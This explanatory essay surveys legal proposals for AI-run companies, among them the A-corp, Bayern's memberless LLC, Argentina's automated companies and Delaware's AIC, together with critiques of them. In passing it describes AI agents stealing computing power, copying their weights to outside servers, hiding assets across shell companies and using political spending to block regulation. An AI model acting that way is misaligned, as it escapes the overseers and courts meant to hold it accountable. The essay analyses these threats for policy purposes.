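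1. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals.
2. A-corps hold the money and computing power, so courts can take them away.
3. The AI systems that hold a company's keys share control only with systems whose goals they trust.
4. Companies that share control badly run out of assets and disappear.
5. The companies that remain each act like one agent with coherent goals, and avoid harm that would cost them damages.

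Software needs computing power, and the design of the law partly determines who holds the assets. The claims about how key-holders will behave and which companies will survive are empirical predictions. The conclusion depends on both predictions and on AI systems responding to penalties, which is a separate empirical question.

Agents need resources, which Arbel and colleagues call the "resource constraint thesis". An agent that runs a vending machine needs stock, and one that searches for new drugs may need licences. Every agent needs computing power to run, and with more of it the agent can run more copies and reason for longer. The agent only has to recognise that it can't achieve its goal without these resources, and doesn't have to fear losing them.

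This is plainly true of an agent with a long-running job, such as managing a warehouse, but less convincing for an agent with a short one. If Claude's only goal is to fix the wifi this morning, a court emptying the company's account next year would not interfere with it. The argument therefore also depends on the prediction that the systems in charge of A-corps will have goals that last long enough for a lawsuit to matter.

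A statute can let A-corps own assets, but it can't ensure that AI systems have no resources outside the company. An agent might steal computing power or copy its own weights to an outside server. Arbel and colleagues reply that weights can't do anything without computing power, like DNA in a test tube, and that anyone selling computing power would prefer to deal with an A-corp because the contract would be enforceable. That preference is also a prediction, and a seller who is paid in advance may not share it, since they would have little reason to sue.

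The human owner can take the resources away as well. If the AI managers want to spend money on something the owner doesn't care about, the owner can withdraw the profits and close the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might let its AI managers use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. An owner might well do this if it made the company more profitable, but no one yet knows whether it would.

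**A key-holder has a reason to keep the master key away from systems it doesn't trust.** If it gives broad permissions to a system with different goals, that system can spend the company's money on its own projects or expose the company to lawsuits. The key-holder couldn't sue to recover the money, because it has no legal identity apart from the company.

Whether a Claude instance can trust its own copies depends on its goal. If its goal is for Claude instances, taken together, to help their users, it can safely share the master key with an exact copy, because the copy will use the company's money as the original would have. But if its goal is to be the one that helps, an exact copy will want to be the one that helps too, and the two will compete for the money. Philosophers call this second kind of goal "indexical" because what it requires depends on who has it.

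It is harder to predict whether copies with different instructions will cooperate. Arbel and colleagues imagine one Claude instance instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. Both might accept any flight, or each might insist on its own destination. If the Istanbul instance holds the key, it can start by letting the Copenhagen instance research cars to the airport, then give it more authority as trust grows. The Copenhagen instance may accept because it can't do anything without the company's resources. Even a system with very different goals could do limited work in return for some computing power. Similarly, human companies hire stock clerks who don't share the founders' vision, but don't let them sign large contracts.

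This is a plausible account of how a capable and cautious manager would behave. But it requires AI systems to understand their own goals and judge those of others, and they may not be able to. Arbel and colleagues concede that an AI system might not know its own goals any better than humans do. Even if it did, this wouldn't help it judge a model made by another company.

Markets are supposed to weed out badly run A-corps, as they already do with human companies. If two systems with conflicting goals both gain broad control of an A-corp, each has a reason to spend the money before the other does, and the company soon runs out. Companies that share control more carefully survive. Over time, developers would build better managers, users would learn which models to trust with a company, and AI systems would learn from one another's failures.

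*The Static Agent Assumption*, a preprint criticising the A-corp, objects that this process is too slow. A capable AI system can do a great deal of harm before its company fails, so selection would mostly penalise past harm instead of preventing it. The objection is strong for a single disaster, since bankrupting the company responsible won't undo the damage. It is weaker for small, frequent harms such as overcharging customers, where losses could drive out a bad manager fairly quickly. The preprint also argues that the nature of an agent's goals can change during a single task, so a penalty designed for a stable agent would fail just when the agent was doing the most harm.

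Selection also favours companies that stay solvent, whether or not they obey the law. An A-corp that makes money by breaking into networks and never gets caught will do better than an honest competitor, so deterrence depends on how reliably harm can be traced to the A-corp that caused it.

**One set of goals might control several companies.** The argument supports, at best, the claim that each A-corp will have one coherent set of goals. But thick identification also requires that each set of goals belong to only one A-corp. Otherwise the problem of the twins Anna and Betty returns. An AI system could do its risky work through one company and keep its assets in another, and a court that seized everything the first company owned would barely affect it. Arbel and colleagues say that registration and start-up capital would cost too much for AI systems to set up a company for each instance, and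 point out that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. However, an AI system would need only two companies to protect its assets. A court could treat companies under common AI control as one, but it would then have to work out which companies shared a controller, which is the kind of inquiry the A-corp was supposed to spare it.

A company's goals can be coherent without being good. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals generally to match those of its AI managers, which may differ from its owner's. They hope the company will avoid unlawful harm because damages are expensive, even if none of its managers has any goal of obeying the law. They compare this to how penalties deter ordinary companies.

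### Why registration would have to be compulsory

Some businesses would ask agents to use A-corps even without legal pressure, because a lender wants to know that a borrower exists and has assets, and a supplier prefers a customer with a good record. But Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to fall short for four reasons.

Many victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car or the target of a deepfake, never choose to deal with an agent and have no chance to ask for its credentials. Agents can also falsely claim to represent an A-corp. A bank that checks signatures won't accept the claim, but an ordinary person might, just as people fall for emails that seem to come from their bank. Some customers and suppliers want to stay anonymous themselves. People who traded on Silk Road, an online market for illegal goods, didn't want to know each other's names. Checking credentials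 also costs money and may drive away business, so even a fairly honest company may prefer not to ask questions whose answers could make it responsible.

Under the proposal, AI agents that take economically significant actions would have to work through a registered A-corp and present its credential. Businesses and platforms would have to check the credential before dealing with an agent, much as banks must identify their customers. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and anyone who presented a false credential could face civil or criminal penalties. A lighter version would apply only in areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, or where agents often affect strangers, as in driving.

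The duty on businesses is likely to work better than the duty on agents. Banks and large platforms are easy to find and have a lot to lose, whereas someone who runs an unregistered agent from home may be hard to find and not worth suing. But people shopping for themselves would face no new checks, so an agent could avoid the requirement by pretending to be a person. Businesses would need some way to tell the two apart. If they asked every customer for proof of identity, ordinary shoppers would lose privacy even though the rule was meant to exempt them.

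US states could add A-corps to the systems they already use to register companies. Other countries would have to cooperate, because an A-corp registered in Delaware might do business in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's A-corps if they meet minimum standards, as they already recognise each other's companies. They admit that agreement would be slow, but expect that rules in a few large economies would push others to follow.

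*The Static Agent Assumption* warns that a compulsory A-corp system would be hard to reform once in place, but supports legislating for the cryptographic register separately. Dividing the proposal this way is sensible, because the register would help victims find someone to sue even if the predictions about self-organising companies were wrong.

### The June 2026 restatement

In June 2026, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib restated their proposal for an audience of corporate lawyers in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The design is largely the same, but they now specify that the government would issue the company's key. They also put more weight on market demand, which they expect to drive much of the early adoption. They ask for legislation to create a public digital register, set rules for checking identity, and make registration compulsory in high-stakes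 fields such as finance and healthcare. This is close to the lighter version in the original paper, though that paper argued that the law should eventually require registration for all agents acting in public.

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to allow "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to state in its charter that it was automated, include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and answer with its own assets for harm its agents caused. Responding to the bill, the three authors approve of the liability rule but think victims would struggle to use it. The bill doesn't provide for registers, keys or disclosure of beneficial owners, so someone harmed by an unknown agent couldn't tell which company to sue.

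The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the Argentine plan on broader grounds, warning that making AI systems into companies would give them a master key to financial, economic and political systems. In their reply on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the three authors say that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that the choice is whether they do so anonymously or under names and with assets that the law can reach. They argue that legal personality would be "a leash" if it came with registration, disclosure and credentials that the state can revoke.

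This is a good argument for registering agents, but it doesn't show that they need to control a company's property. A system that tied each agent to a human or company would also let authorities identify who was acting, and could include credentials that the state can revoke. The case for letting AI systems control assets depends on the further claim that losing those assets would change how the systems behave.

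Giving AI systems control of assets is also risky because a system might behave well for years while its company grew rich, then use the wealth to cause harm on a much larger scale. Arbel and colleagues reply that a dangerous system would seek resources in any case, and that a court can confiscate wealth held openly by an A-corp. A system with a lawful way to pursue its goals would also gain less by breaking the law, and other A-corps that profited from a stable legal order would have a reason to help stop it. If A-corps came to own a large part of the economy, they add, governments could tax them and redistribute the money. These safeguards depend on governments acting early, because it would be much easier to confiscate the assets of a small company that fixes people's wifi than those of a company that ran the country's banks.

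## Proposals for companies with no human in charge

An A-corp would have AI managers but a human owner who could close it. Other proposals would also let an AI agent run a company, and at least one would leave the company with no human owner. Supporters often argue that such companies will appear whatever the law does. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that a ban is unlikely to succeed. They think if the United States offers no supervised legal form, businesses run by AI will move offshore, onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes law into AI systems, so both have a stake in the forecast.

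The case for doing without a human owner rests on a different worry, that an agent might keep running with nobody to trace it to, because someone deliberately set it free or its owner died. soniafpearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* explores whether the law should require such agents to hold assets that a court could seize, but doesn't recommend this. The A-corp doesn't cover these agents because it needs an identifiable owner. But an agent that must put up capital to register has to get the money first. Unless somebody lends it the money, it will already have shown that it can earn money without registering.

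### The company whose last member leaves

A limited liability company, or LLC, is an American business form that protects its owners, called members, from the company's debts. State laws let the members set most of the company's internal rules in a contract called the operating agreement. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) that members could use this freedom to put an algorithm permanently in charge.

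1. A person forms an LLC by filing papers with a state, and becomes its only member.
2. The member makes an operating agreement, possibly with the company itself as the other party. It commits the company to do whatever an algorithm decides, within any conditions the agreement sets.
3. The member leaves the company.
4. The company carries on without members, and the agreement still binds it to the algorithm's decisions.

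The algorithm never becomes a legal person, and on this argument it doesn't need to, because the company already is one. Under the operating agreement, the algorithm's output counts as the company's decision, much as a vote of the directors does in an ordinary company. If the algorithm decided to rent a server, the company would be the tenant, and the landlord could sue it for unpaid rent.

Only the last member's departure is unusual, since a member who stays can already agree to follow a program's decisions. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted in some form, dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern treats this as a default that an operating agreement can change. The model law lists the rules that an agreement can't change, and the 90-day rule isn't on the list. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogs*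 (2018), Matthew Scherer examined New York's law, the model law and court decisions on legal personality, and concluded that a company couldn't last without members. The list supports Bayern's reading, but a judge could reasonably doubt that legislators who gave an empty company 90 days to find a new member also meant to let it exist for ever without one.

Bayern's second method avoids the 90-day rule. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, with identical agreements that give the algorithm control. A becomes a member of B, B becomes a member of A, and the founder leaves both. Each company then has a member, but no human owns either one. Corporate law often prevents this kind of circular ownership by restricting voting rights, but LLC law generally doesn't. Scherer accepted that an AI system could effectively control an LLC through a loophole in existing law.

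Even if the method is lawful, it leaves nobody to look after the company. No member could go to court if the algorithm broke the agreement's conditions, or replace the algorithm if it stopped working. The founder would also have to put money into the company before leaving, or a victim who won a claim against it would collect nothing.

The two people who announced Delaware's proposal have described the existing law differently. Nay co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. Patibanda-Sanchez, however, told Delaware's AI commission that agentic AI probably couldn't start an LLC because the process involves various "human touches", GovTech reported. The two statements are compatible, because Bayern's method uses a human founder. But the lack of a clear prohibition is weaker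 than permission, and it probably wouldn't be enough for a bank asked to open an account for a company with no members.

### "Electronic persons" in the European Parliament

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robots. Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider several ways of paying for the harm that robots cause. One was to eventually give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament also suggested possibly applying electronic personality to cases where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

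The same list includes other options that could provide the money. Producers or owners could have to buy insurance for their robots, as drivers do for cars. A compensation fund could cover harm that insurance did not cover. A manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into a fund, or helped to buy insurance, could get limited liability in return. Each robot would have a number in an EU register, so anyone dealing with it could look up its fund and the limits on what the fund would pay.

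Together, these options would give a robot much of what a small company has, including money set aside for its debts, a public registration and a limit on what its backers can lose. But insurance, the fund and the register could all work without making the robot a legal person, so electronic personality would mainly have changed who was named in the claim.

The resolution had no legal force, and the Commission never proposed the new status. An EU advisory body, the European Economic and Social Committee, opposed the status within months. In October 2020 Parliament itself said, in a resolution on liability for AI, that it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality.

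### Organisations that run on smart contracts

American states have gone further with a simpler kind of software. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members usually hold digital tokens and make decisions through smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. For example, if enough token holders vote to pay a supplier, the smart contract sends the money without a treasurer.

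Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that let a DAO register as an LLC. Its founders could choose to have it managed by its members or "algorithmically managed", meaning managed by a smart contract. Algorithmic management was allowed only if somebody could update the smart contract, and the company had to give a public identifier for the contract so that outsiders could find the code. Wyoming amended the law in 2022 to give management to the members, either alone or together with smart contracts. Tennessee passed a similar law that year for what it calls decentralised organisations, and allowed management by smart contract.

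These laws are only partial precedents for letting software manage a company. A typical smart contract carries out rules that people wrote in advance, often after people have voted, and anyone who can read the code can work out what it will do. An AI agent chooses its own means, and nobody can predict its choices by reading its weights. A supplier can therefore learn much more about a DAO from its published smart contract than about an AI-run company from the model's version number. Elsewhere, by contrast, a handful of US states have introduced bills that would explicitly bar AI from legal personhood, according to soniafpearson.

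### Argentina's automated companies

The Argentine bill that the A-corp proposal criticised for lacking registers and keys would replace the country's whole companies law. According to El Cronista, current Argentine law does not provide for a company without persons, whether humans or other companies that humans represent.

Article 14 of the bill covers any company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the definition, which depends on who does the work and doesn't mention who owns the company. A family's web shop run by AI agents could therefore qualify, and so could an automated subsidiary set up by a bank.

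Press accounts are less clear on whether an AI agent could be the owner. soniafpearson describes the plan as letting AI agents own their corporations. But Alejandro Ramírez, the official in charge of the companies inspectorate, told Congress that the bill covers only companies that identify their partners or beneficial owners. He said the aim was to respect international rules against money laundering, as El Cronista's *Sociedades con IA* reported. Ramírez's account is the more reliable guide to the government's intentions. It also partly answers the objection that Argentina would not require disclosure of beneficial owners, since the duty might come from rules against money laundering instead of Article 14. But disclosure to officials is of limited use to victims unless they can also get the owner's name.

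If an automated company's assets didn't cover the harm it caused, its owners' liability would depend on the type of company. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told Congress that an automated company would be a subtype of the *sociedad anónima*, a share company with limited liability. But the definition that MDZ quotes would allow any type of company in the law. If that wording survives, owners could choose a type that gives them more or less protection.

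President Javier Milei defended the bill in the *Financial Times*, as its critics on the CLS Blue Sky Blog noted. Lawyers who advise businesses have made a commercial case for it. Marcelo David, of an Argentine institute for family businesses, told El Cronista that some blockchain, payment and digital-wallet companies already operate almost without people and that the bill would give them a more suitable legal form. Christian Fox, a company lawyer, thought the new forms might help channel investment. Neither point is specific to limited liability for AI, because an investor in a payments company can already get limited liability by buying shares in an ordinary company.

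Fox also pointed out a weakness in the duty to warn the public. A company would have to disclose that it was automated only if autonomous agents ran it entirely. A business could therefore avoid the disclosure by keeping one human clerk, and its customers would face nearly the same risks without the warning.

The bill would generally reduce state supervision of companies. Public registers couldn't issue rules restricting what the law allows, and a company could combine unrelated activities, according to El Día Online's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*. The bill recognises DAOs, but not companies that use blockchain only for record-keeping or administration. Fox thought the bill might be fairly strict about DAO tokens, because it would require information about every holder.

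The bill stalled after reaching the Senate. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reported that the governing party revived it in committee on 11 August. At a hearing that month, specialists disagreed about the reform, and the committee's chair called another session for the following week, which was the last reported step. No report up to December 2026 showed the Senate passing the bill. Several of the objections had little to do with AI. Officials from two provinces said the bill would take over powers that the constitution reserves to the provinces, and a law professor complained that it put no environmental or human rights duties on large companies. Whether the proposal for automated companies passes may therefore depend on arguments about other parts of the bill.

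### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware matters because so many American companies register there, and its proposal is much more detailed than Argentina's. A state committee produced the text in June 2026, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez announced the plan in July. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Delaware AIC* that one of them would run the scheme and the other founded the company building it. The state also has a financial interest, since company taxes and fees bring in about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a public meeting that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to state revenues, according to Spotlight Delaware.

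A Delaware General Assembly draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new kind of legal person, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AIC could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a temporary scheme in which officials let selected businesses run supervised trials.

**Owner and manager.** An AIC would have exactly one member. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe this member as "a person or an entity", and the draft's general rules would allow an individual. But only an organisation formed under Delaware law could apply to join the sandbox, so an individual would first have to set one up, such as an ordinary LLC. The manager would have to be an AI agent. If the company lost its manager, the member would run the business and appoint a new AI agent within 30 days.

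The draft would stop an AIC from using either of Bayern's methods, because an AIC with no member would dissolve and one AIC couldn't be the member of another. But the draft doesn't require a human at the top of the chain of ownership. An ordinary Delaware LLC could own the AIC, and Bayern's second method might leave that LLC without a human owner. The applicant would still have to name a human contact and disclose the legal record of its key personnel, which should give officials a good chance of noticing the lack of a human owner.

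**Activities.** An AIC could own property, make contracts and carry on any lawful business except banking, as long as it kept to a purpose stated in its founding document. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that it could do anything a company can do, including filing and defending lawsuits. But the draft allows only the member to start a lawsuit in the company's name. The AI manager could presumably defend the company against a claim, but would have to ask the member to bring one.

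An applicant could also ask for exemptions from particular state rules or licences, but the agency responsible for each would have to agree. Criminal and consumer protection law would always apply. The draft is narrower than its publicity suggests, because an AIC could test its business only with "counterparties", which the text defines as entities, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell bookkeeping to a shop but not to the shop's owner as an individual. This may be a drafting error, since another clause sets out where counterparties can send consumer complaints.

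**Supervision.** A committee with ten voting members would decide who could take part. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the head of the state's AI commission, or their deputies, would also sit on it. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with experience of AI, and the Secretary of State would choose the other two members. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the sandbox could last up to 30 months. Applicants would have to swear that they could shut down their agent. The Secretary of State could suspend a participant or order its AIC to dissolve. The participant could appeal to the committee, but could not go to court under the usual rules for reviewing official decisions.

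The AI manager would have to keep signed records of everything it did, and the member would keep the business's records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. The company's founding document would be public and name the member, but most of what participants gave the committee would be confidential. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to provide its registration number, the member's contact details and the test's end date. It would also have to explain the liability shield and state that Delaware didn't endorse it.

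These disclosures would help a supplier decide whether to trust an AIC, but they would not help a stranger such as the defence contractor in the home-network case, who would learn of the company only after the break-in.

**Knowledge and intention.** Courts would presume that an AIC knew any fact its agent held or could derive from its structure, abilities and training. They would also presume that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, much as Ayres and Balkin proposed. The presumption about knowledge is extremely broad. A model trained on much of the internet can probably derive most published safety warnings, so a company sued for negligence would probably be presumed to have known about them. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the proposal, notes uncertainty about how these presumptions would work in practice.

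**Capital and liability.** The AIC's assets would have to exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount that the Secretary of State would set. The draft gives no figure. The member would have to put in enough cash for the company to pay its debts and stay above the minimum, and the company couldn't pay profits to the member if doing so would take it below that amount. It could buy insurance but wouldn't have to.

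If the AIC had adequate capital when the harm occurred, the member normally wouldn't be liable for what the company did. This protection wouldn't apply if the member used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or let it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. A violation could count as wilful even if the member didn't know that the law prohibited the conduct but should have, which is closer to carelessness than the word "wilful" suggests. The member would also remain liable under other law for its own conduct.

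The clauses on capital seem to conflict with the member's limited liability. The member would have to keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors could enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC holding $50,000 lost a lawsuit for $2 million. It would no longer have adequate capital, so the victim could argue that the member had to make up the difference. If that argument succeeded, limited liability would protect the member from very little. The drafters probably didn't intend this, because Zeberkiewicz described limited liability as the incentive to join. Legislators should decide whether they want limited liability or the duty to add capital before anyone invests in reliance on limited liability.

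Delaware hadn't enacted the proposal by December 2026. Fasken reported on 30 November that the proposal was waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027. Fasken also said the AI agent would need built-in limits and would have to check each planned activity against them. The June draft doesn't require this, so the text may have changed since. Because the draft imposes a tax, it would need a three-fifths majority in both houses. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reported that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that he was concerned AI companies could use the scheme to escape responsibility. *« Aucun humain aux commandes »* reported that he asked for documents by 9 November and hinted at federal legislation.

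### How the proposals compare

Most of these proposals remove the human manager but keep some kind of owner. They differ mainly in how much money the owner must provide and what a victim could learn from a public register.

| Proposal | Human owner required | Human manager required | Capital or insurance | Public register | Who can be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern's LLC | No | No | No special requirement | Ordinary company filing | The company |
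| European Parliament's "electronic person" | Not specified | Not specified | Insurance or a compensation fund | EU register of robots and their funds | Potentially the robot, with a fund or insurer paying |
| Wyoming and Tennessee DAOs | A member, who may be another company | Tennessee: no. Wyoming: members manage, alone or with software | No special requirement | Company filing; Wyoming also requires an identifier for the smart contract | The company |
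| Argentina's automated company | Identified partners or beneficial owners, according to officials | Not for ordinary operations | No special requirement reported | Ordinary company registration, with a label in the name | The company; its owners too, if its type allows |
| Delaware's AIC | One member, which in the sandbox must be a Delaware organisation | No, except while replacing the AI manager | Minimum capital; insurance optional | Founding document, including the member's name | The AIC, and the member in some cases |
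| A-corp | Yes | No | Start-up capital | Owners, keys and permissions | The A-corp, and its owners in exceptional cases |

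## The case against giving AI agents a legal identity

Under the A-corp and Delaware's AIC, a company would still have an owner, but Bayern's method could leave it without one. Bayern saw little harm in that, because he thought an algorithm could already do most of what a company can do if one person or company is willing to cooperate with it. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) replied that companies with no humans would be much more dangerous than an algorithm with a human accomplice. He calls a company or other legal person an algorithmic entity if an algorithm makes its decisions without any human taking part. A human may have written the algorithm, as long as nobody can still change it.

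One of his examples is a program that locks people's files and demands a ransom. It could collect the ransom in bitcoin without any legal status. But it couldn't rent an office, open a bank account, sue a supplier or have goods delivered from Amazon, because these require an identity. Pretending to be human would involve fraud, which somebody might discover at any time. A company would give the program a lawful identity. Business people are used to dealing with companies through a changing set of employees and agents, so they might never notice that no human was in charge.

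LoPucki argues that removing the human makes matters worse, partly because almost any human accomplice will refuse to do some things, while an algorithm will refuse only what someone has programmed it to refuse. This assumption about algorithms was reasonable in 2018, but developers now train AI models to refuse many criminal requests, so an agent may sometimes refuse more than a human accomplice would. The training isn't reliable, however, and someone who wants a criminal company will choose a model that complies or modify one so that it does.

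A government can also threaten a human controller with prison, and friends and colleagues can apply pressure. An algorithmic entity that plans a bombing risks only the resources it spends on the plan. LoPucki concludes that nobody can deter such an entity from its goals, as distinct from particular means of achieving them. That still leaves room for deterrence, because the law mostly restricts means. For example, people are allowed to want to be rich as long as they don't rob banks. If an AI-run company held assets that a court could take, its managers might also have a reason to avoid robbery, as Arbel and colleagues expect of an A-corp.

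Algorithmic entities would also be easy to copy. When LoPucki wrote, Delaware would form a company within an hour for $1,000, and Arizona charged $50 for slower service. A court that dissolved one copy would not affect copies in other countries. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90 per cent likely to ban algorithmic entities, and says that an entity with a copy in all ten would, on average, survive in one. But the chance that at least one copy survives is about 65 per cent if the ten decisions are independent, and probably lower in practice, because governments influence each other.

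People might start companies run by algorithms for many reasons, including terrorism, charity and curiosity, but the most important one for accountability is to avoid blame. A founder could tell an algorithm to maximise profits, let it choose the method, and give up control. If the algorithm then committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it, and might have to settle for a lesser charge of launching the algorithm recklessly.

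### Competition to register companies

Bayern thought legislatures could easily change the law if they disliked companies with no humans. LoPucki thinks competition between governments would prevent this. A company can do business almost anywhere while remaining subject to the company law of the place where it registered. Governments earn money from registrations, and some, like Delaware, depend on it. If one state banned algorithmic entities, founders would register elsewhere and the state would lose some of this income.

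He tested part of this argument himself. Delaware requires company directors to be human, but he formed a Delaware corporation whose founding document said that a limited liability company would manage it instead of directors. The state accepted the filing, which suggests that officials wouldn't stop such an arrangement, though a court might not uphold it. Britain and Switzerland are stricter and prohibit two companies from owning each other, which rules out the simple form of Bayern's second method. A founder could still run the circle of ownership through several countries, or pay someone to hold the shares and follow the algorithm's instructions.

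An entity that faced a new restriction could form a second company in a place with looser rules, transfer its assets there and dissolve the first. Countries can't always keep such companies out. In the *Centros* case of 1999, the European Court of Justice held that Denmark had to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, even though the arrangement avoided Denmark's stricter rules on share capital.

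Algorithmic entities would also be hard to find among the many companies whose human owners are anonymous. LoPucki cites a study in which researchers led by J. C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent required no identity documents. In an earlier experiment, Sharman formed a Nevada company without his name on its formation papers. He then opened an online account for it at one of the five largest American banks, using a scan of a driving licence with an old address.

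LoPucki lists four changes that governments would need to make to prevent algorithmic entities or control them:

1. Regulate artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) directly, by requiring certain features in its programming and checking that developers have installed them.
2. Prohibit algorithms from controlling companies and other legal entities.
3. Require all entities to reveal their beneficial owners.
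4. Change treaties so that authorities in different countries can trace money automatically and in real time.

He expected these changes to be difficult or impossible to make in time. Experience with ownership disclosure partly supports him. A 2016 estimate put a federal disclosure bill's chance of passing at 1 per cent. Congress later passed a disclosure law, but Arbel and colleagues note that by March 2025 the Treasury was exempting companies formed in the United States.

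In their brief reply to LoPucki, Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that AI-run companies might move to lightly regulated places. They think governments could reduce the problem by imposing rules at points that businesses can't easily avoid, such as access to American markets and computing power. A company registered offshore would still need an A-corp credential to sell to American businesses or rent servers. Customers who preferred to deal with accountable companies would add to the pressure to get one.

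Rules about market access would apply to a company wherever it was registered, so moving its registration would be much less useful. LoPucki himself says that a government can seize assets in its territory and set conditions for foreign companies that want to do business there. American states have used this power sparingly, and generally ask companies from elsewhere only to identify themselves, appoint someone to accept legal documents and pay a fee. The US Constitution also limits how far states can restrict interstate commerce, so a strict rule would probably have to come from Congress.

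Control over computing power is less promising for simple businesses. LoPucki estimates that a program to run a network of vending machines might need only a computer costing a few hundred dollars. The most capable agents need much more computing power, so its suppliers would have more influence over them. But neither form of control would do much to stop an entity that sells to criminals, since someone hiring a hacker won't ask for a credential.

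The two sides are also partly discussing different kinds of entity. An A-corp whose human owner could actually intervene would not be an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense.

### Temples, companies and the people who act for them

Shruti Rajagopalan's argument from history is also about the lack of a human who acts for the AI agent. The Roman *universitas* was a body, such as a town or guild, that could own property separately from its members, but people had to act for it. A Hindu idol in India can own a temple's land and sue, but a human manager looks after the land and instructs the lawyers, and a court can remove a manager who steals from the temple. According to Rajagopalan's abstract, quoted by Marginal Revolution, AI agents reverse this arrangement because they act for themselves in practice but have no legal status.

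She distinguishes agents that one firm both builds and deploys, agents with a separate but known developer and deployer, and agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. She then tests five kinds of liability on each: agency law, product liability, negligence, strict liability (which requires no proof of fault) and enterprise liability (which makes a business pay for risks that its activities create). All five fail for the third type because there is no one to hold liable. Build 3847.20b might be such an agent if investigators never found out who had started it.

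Making such an agent a legal person wouldn't help. Rajagopalan writes that it would supply "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". The defence contractor could name the agent as the defendant, but nobody would answer the claim, there would be no money to pay damages, and the agent could keep running.

Rajagopalan would not grant agents personhood but would borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and road haulage. She lists six requirements: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, lifecycle traceability and suspension. In the home-network case, MeshBoost might have to register its agents and give each one an identifier, which other systems would check before dealing with the agent. MeshBoost would also have to show that it had insurance or enough money to pay for harm, and keep records of each agent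 from launch to shutdown. If an agent caused harm, a regulator could order MeshBoost to suspend it.

This would give victims a responsible person and a source of money without letting the agent own anything. Like other registration schemes, it would work less well against someone who deliberately released an anonymous agent.

The A-corp would have assets and an owner, and a court could dissolve it, so Rajagopalan's criticism of "bare" personhood doesn't apply to it. But no human would run the company. A court could find the owner, and the owner could replace the AI manager, but the owner might be unable to explain why the company had connected to the contractor's network.

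Critics of the European Parliament's idea of "electronic persons" made similar arguments. In 2018, experts in AI, law and other fields sent the European Commission an open letter that considered three models for a robot's legal status. If the law treated robots like natural persons, they would gain human rights. If it treated them like companies or trusts, they would still need humans to direct or manage them. The signatories also thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. That criticism is weaker now that AI agents can carry out long tasks by themselves, but the argument that companies and trusts need humans to run them doesn't depend on what robots can do.

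In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accepted that a legislature could make a machine a legal person but argued that it shouldn't. People could use electronic persons to avoid liability, for example by giving them too little money to pay damages, and victims would struggle to hold the machines accountable instead. Diamantis's later proposal to treat an algorithm's conduct as the company's own is consistent with this view, since it gives victims someone to sue without creating a new legal person.

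The philosophers Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argue in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (2019) that corporate responsibility is a poor model for AI. One difference is that humans make an ordinary company's decisions, and they may lose their bonuses, jobs or reputations if it receives a large fine. Arbel and colleagues think AI systems needn't care about such things as long as they behave as if they had goals. But evidence that fines deter ordinary companies gives the A-corp only limited support, because humans run those companies.

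### Money to lose and money to use

soniafpearson reports that when President Milei promoted Argentina's automated companies, Yuval Noah Harari asked what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to put in prison. This is a good objection to granting an AI agent legal personhood alone, but it is weaker against a company with assets that a court can seize. However, giving an AI-run company enough money for penalties to deter it also gives it money to spend on other things.

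In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that companies have a constitutional right to spend money to influence elections. LoPucki argues that algorithmic entities would probably have the same right, and could hide behind layers of other companies while using it. They could then help defeat any law that would ban them.

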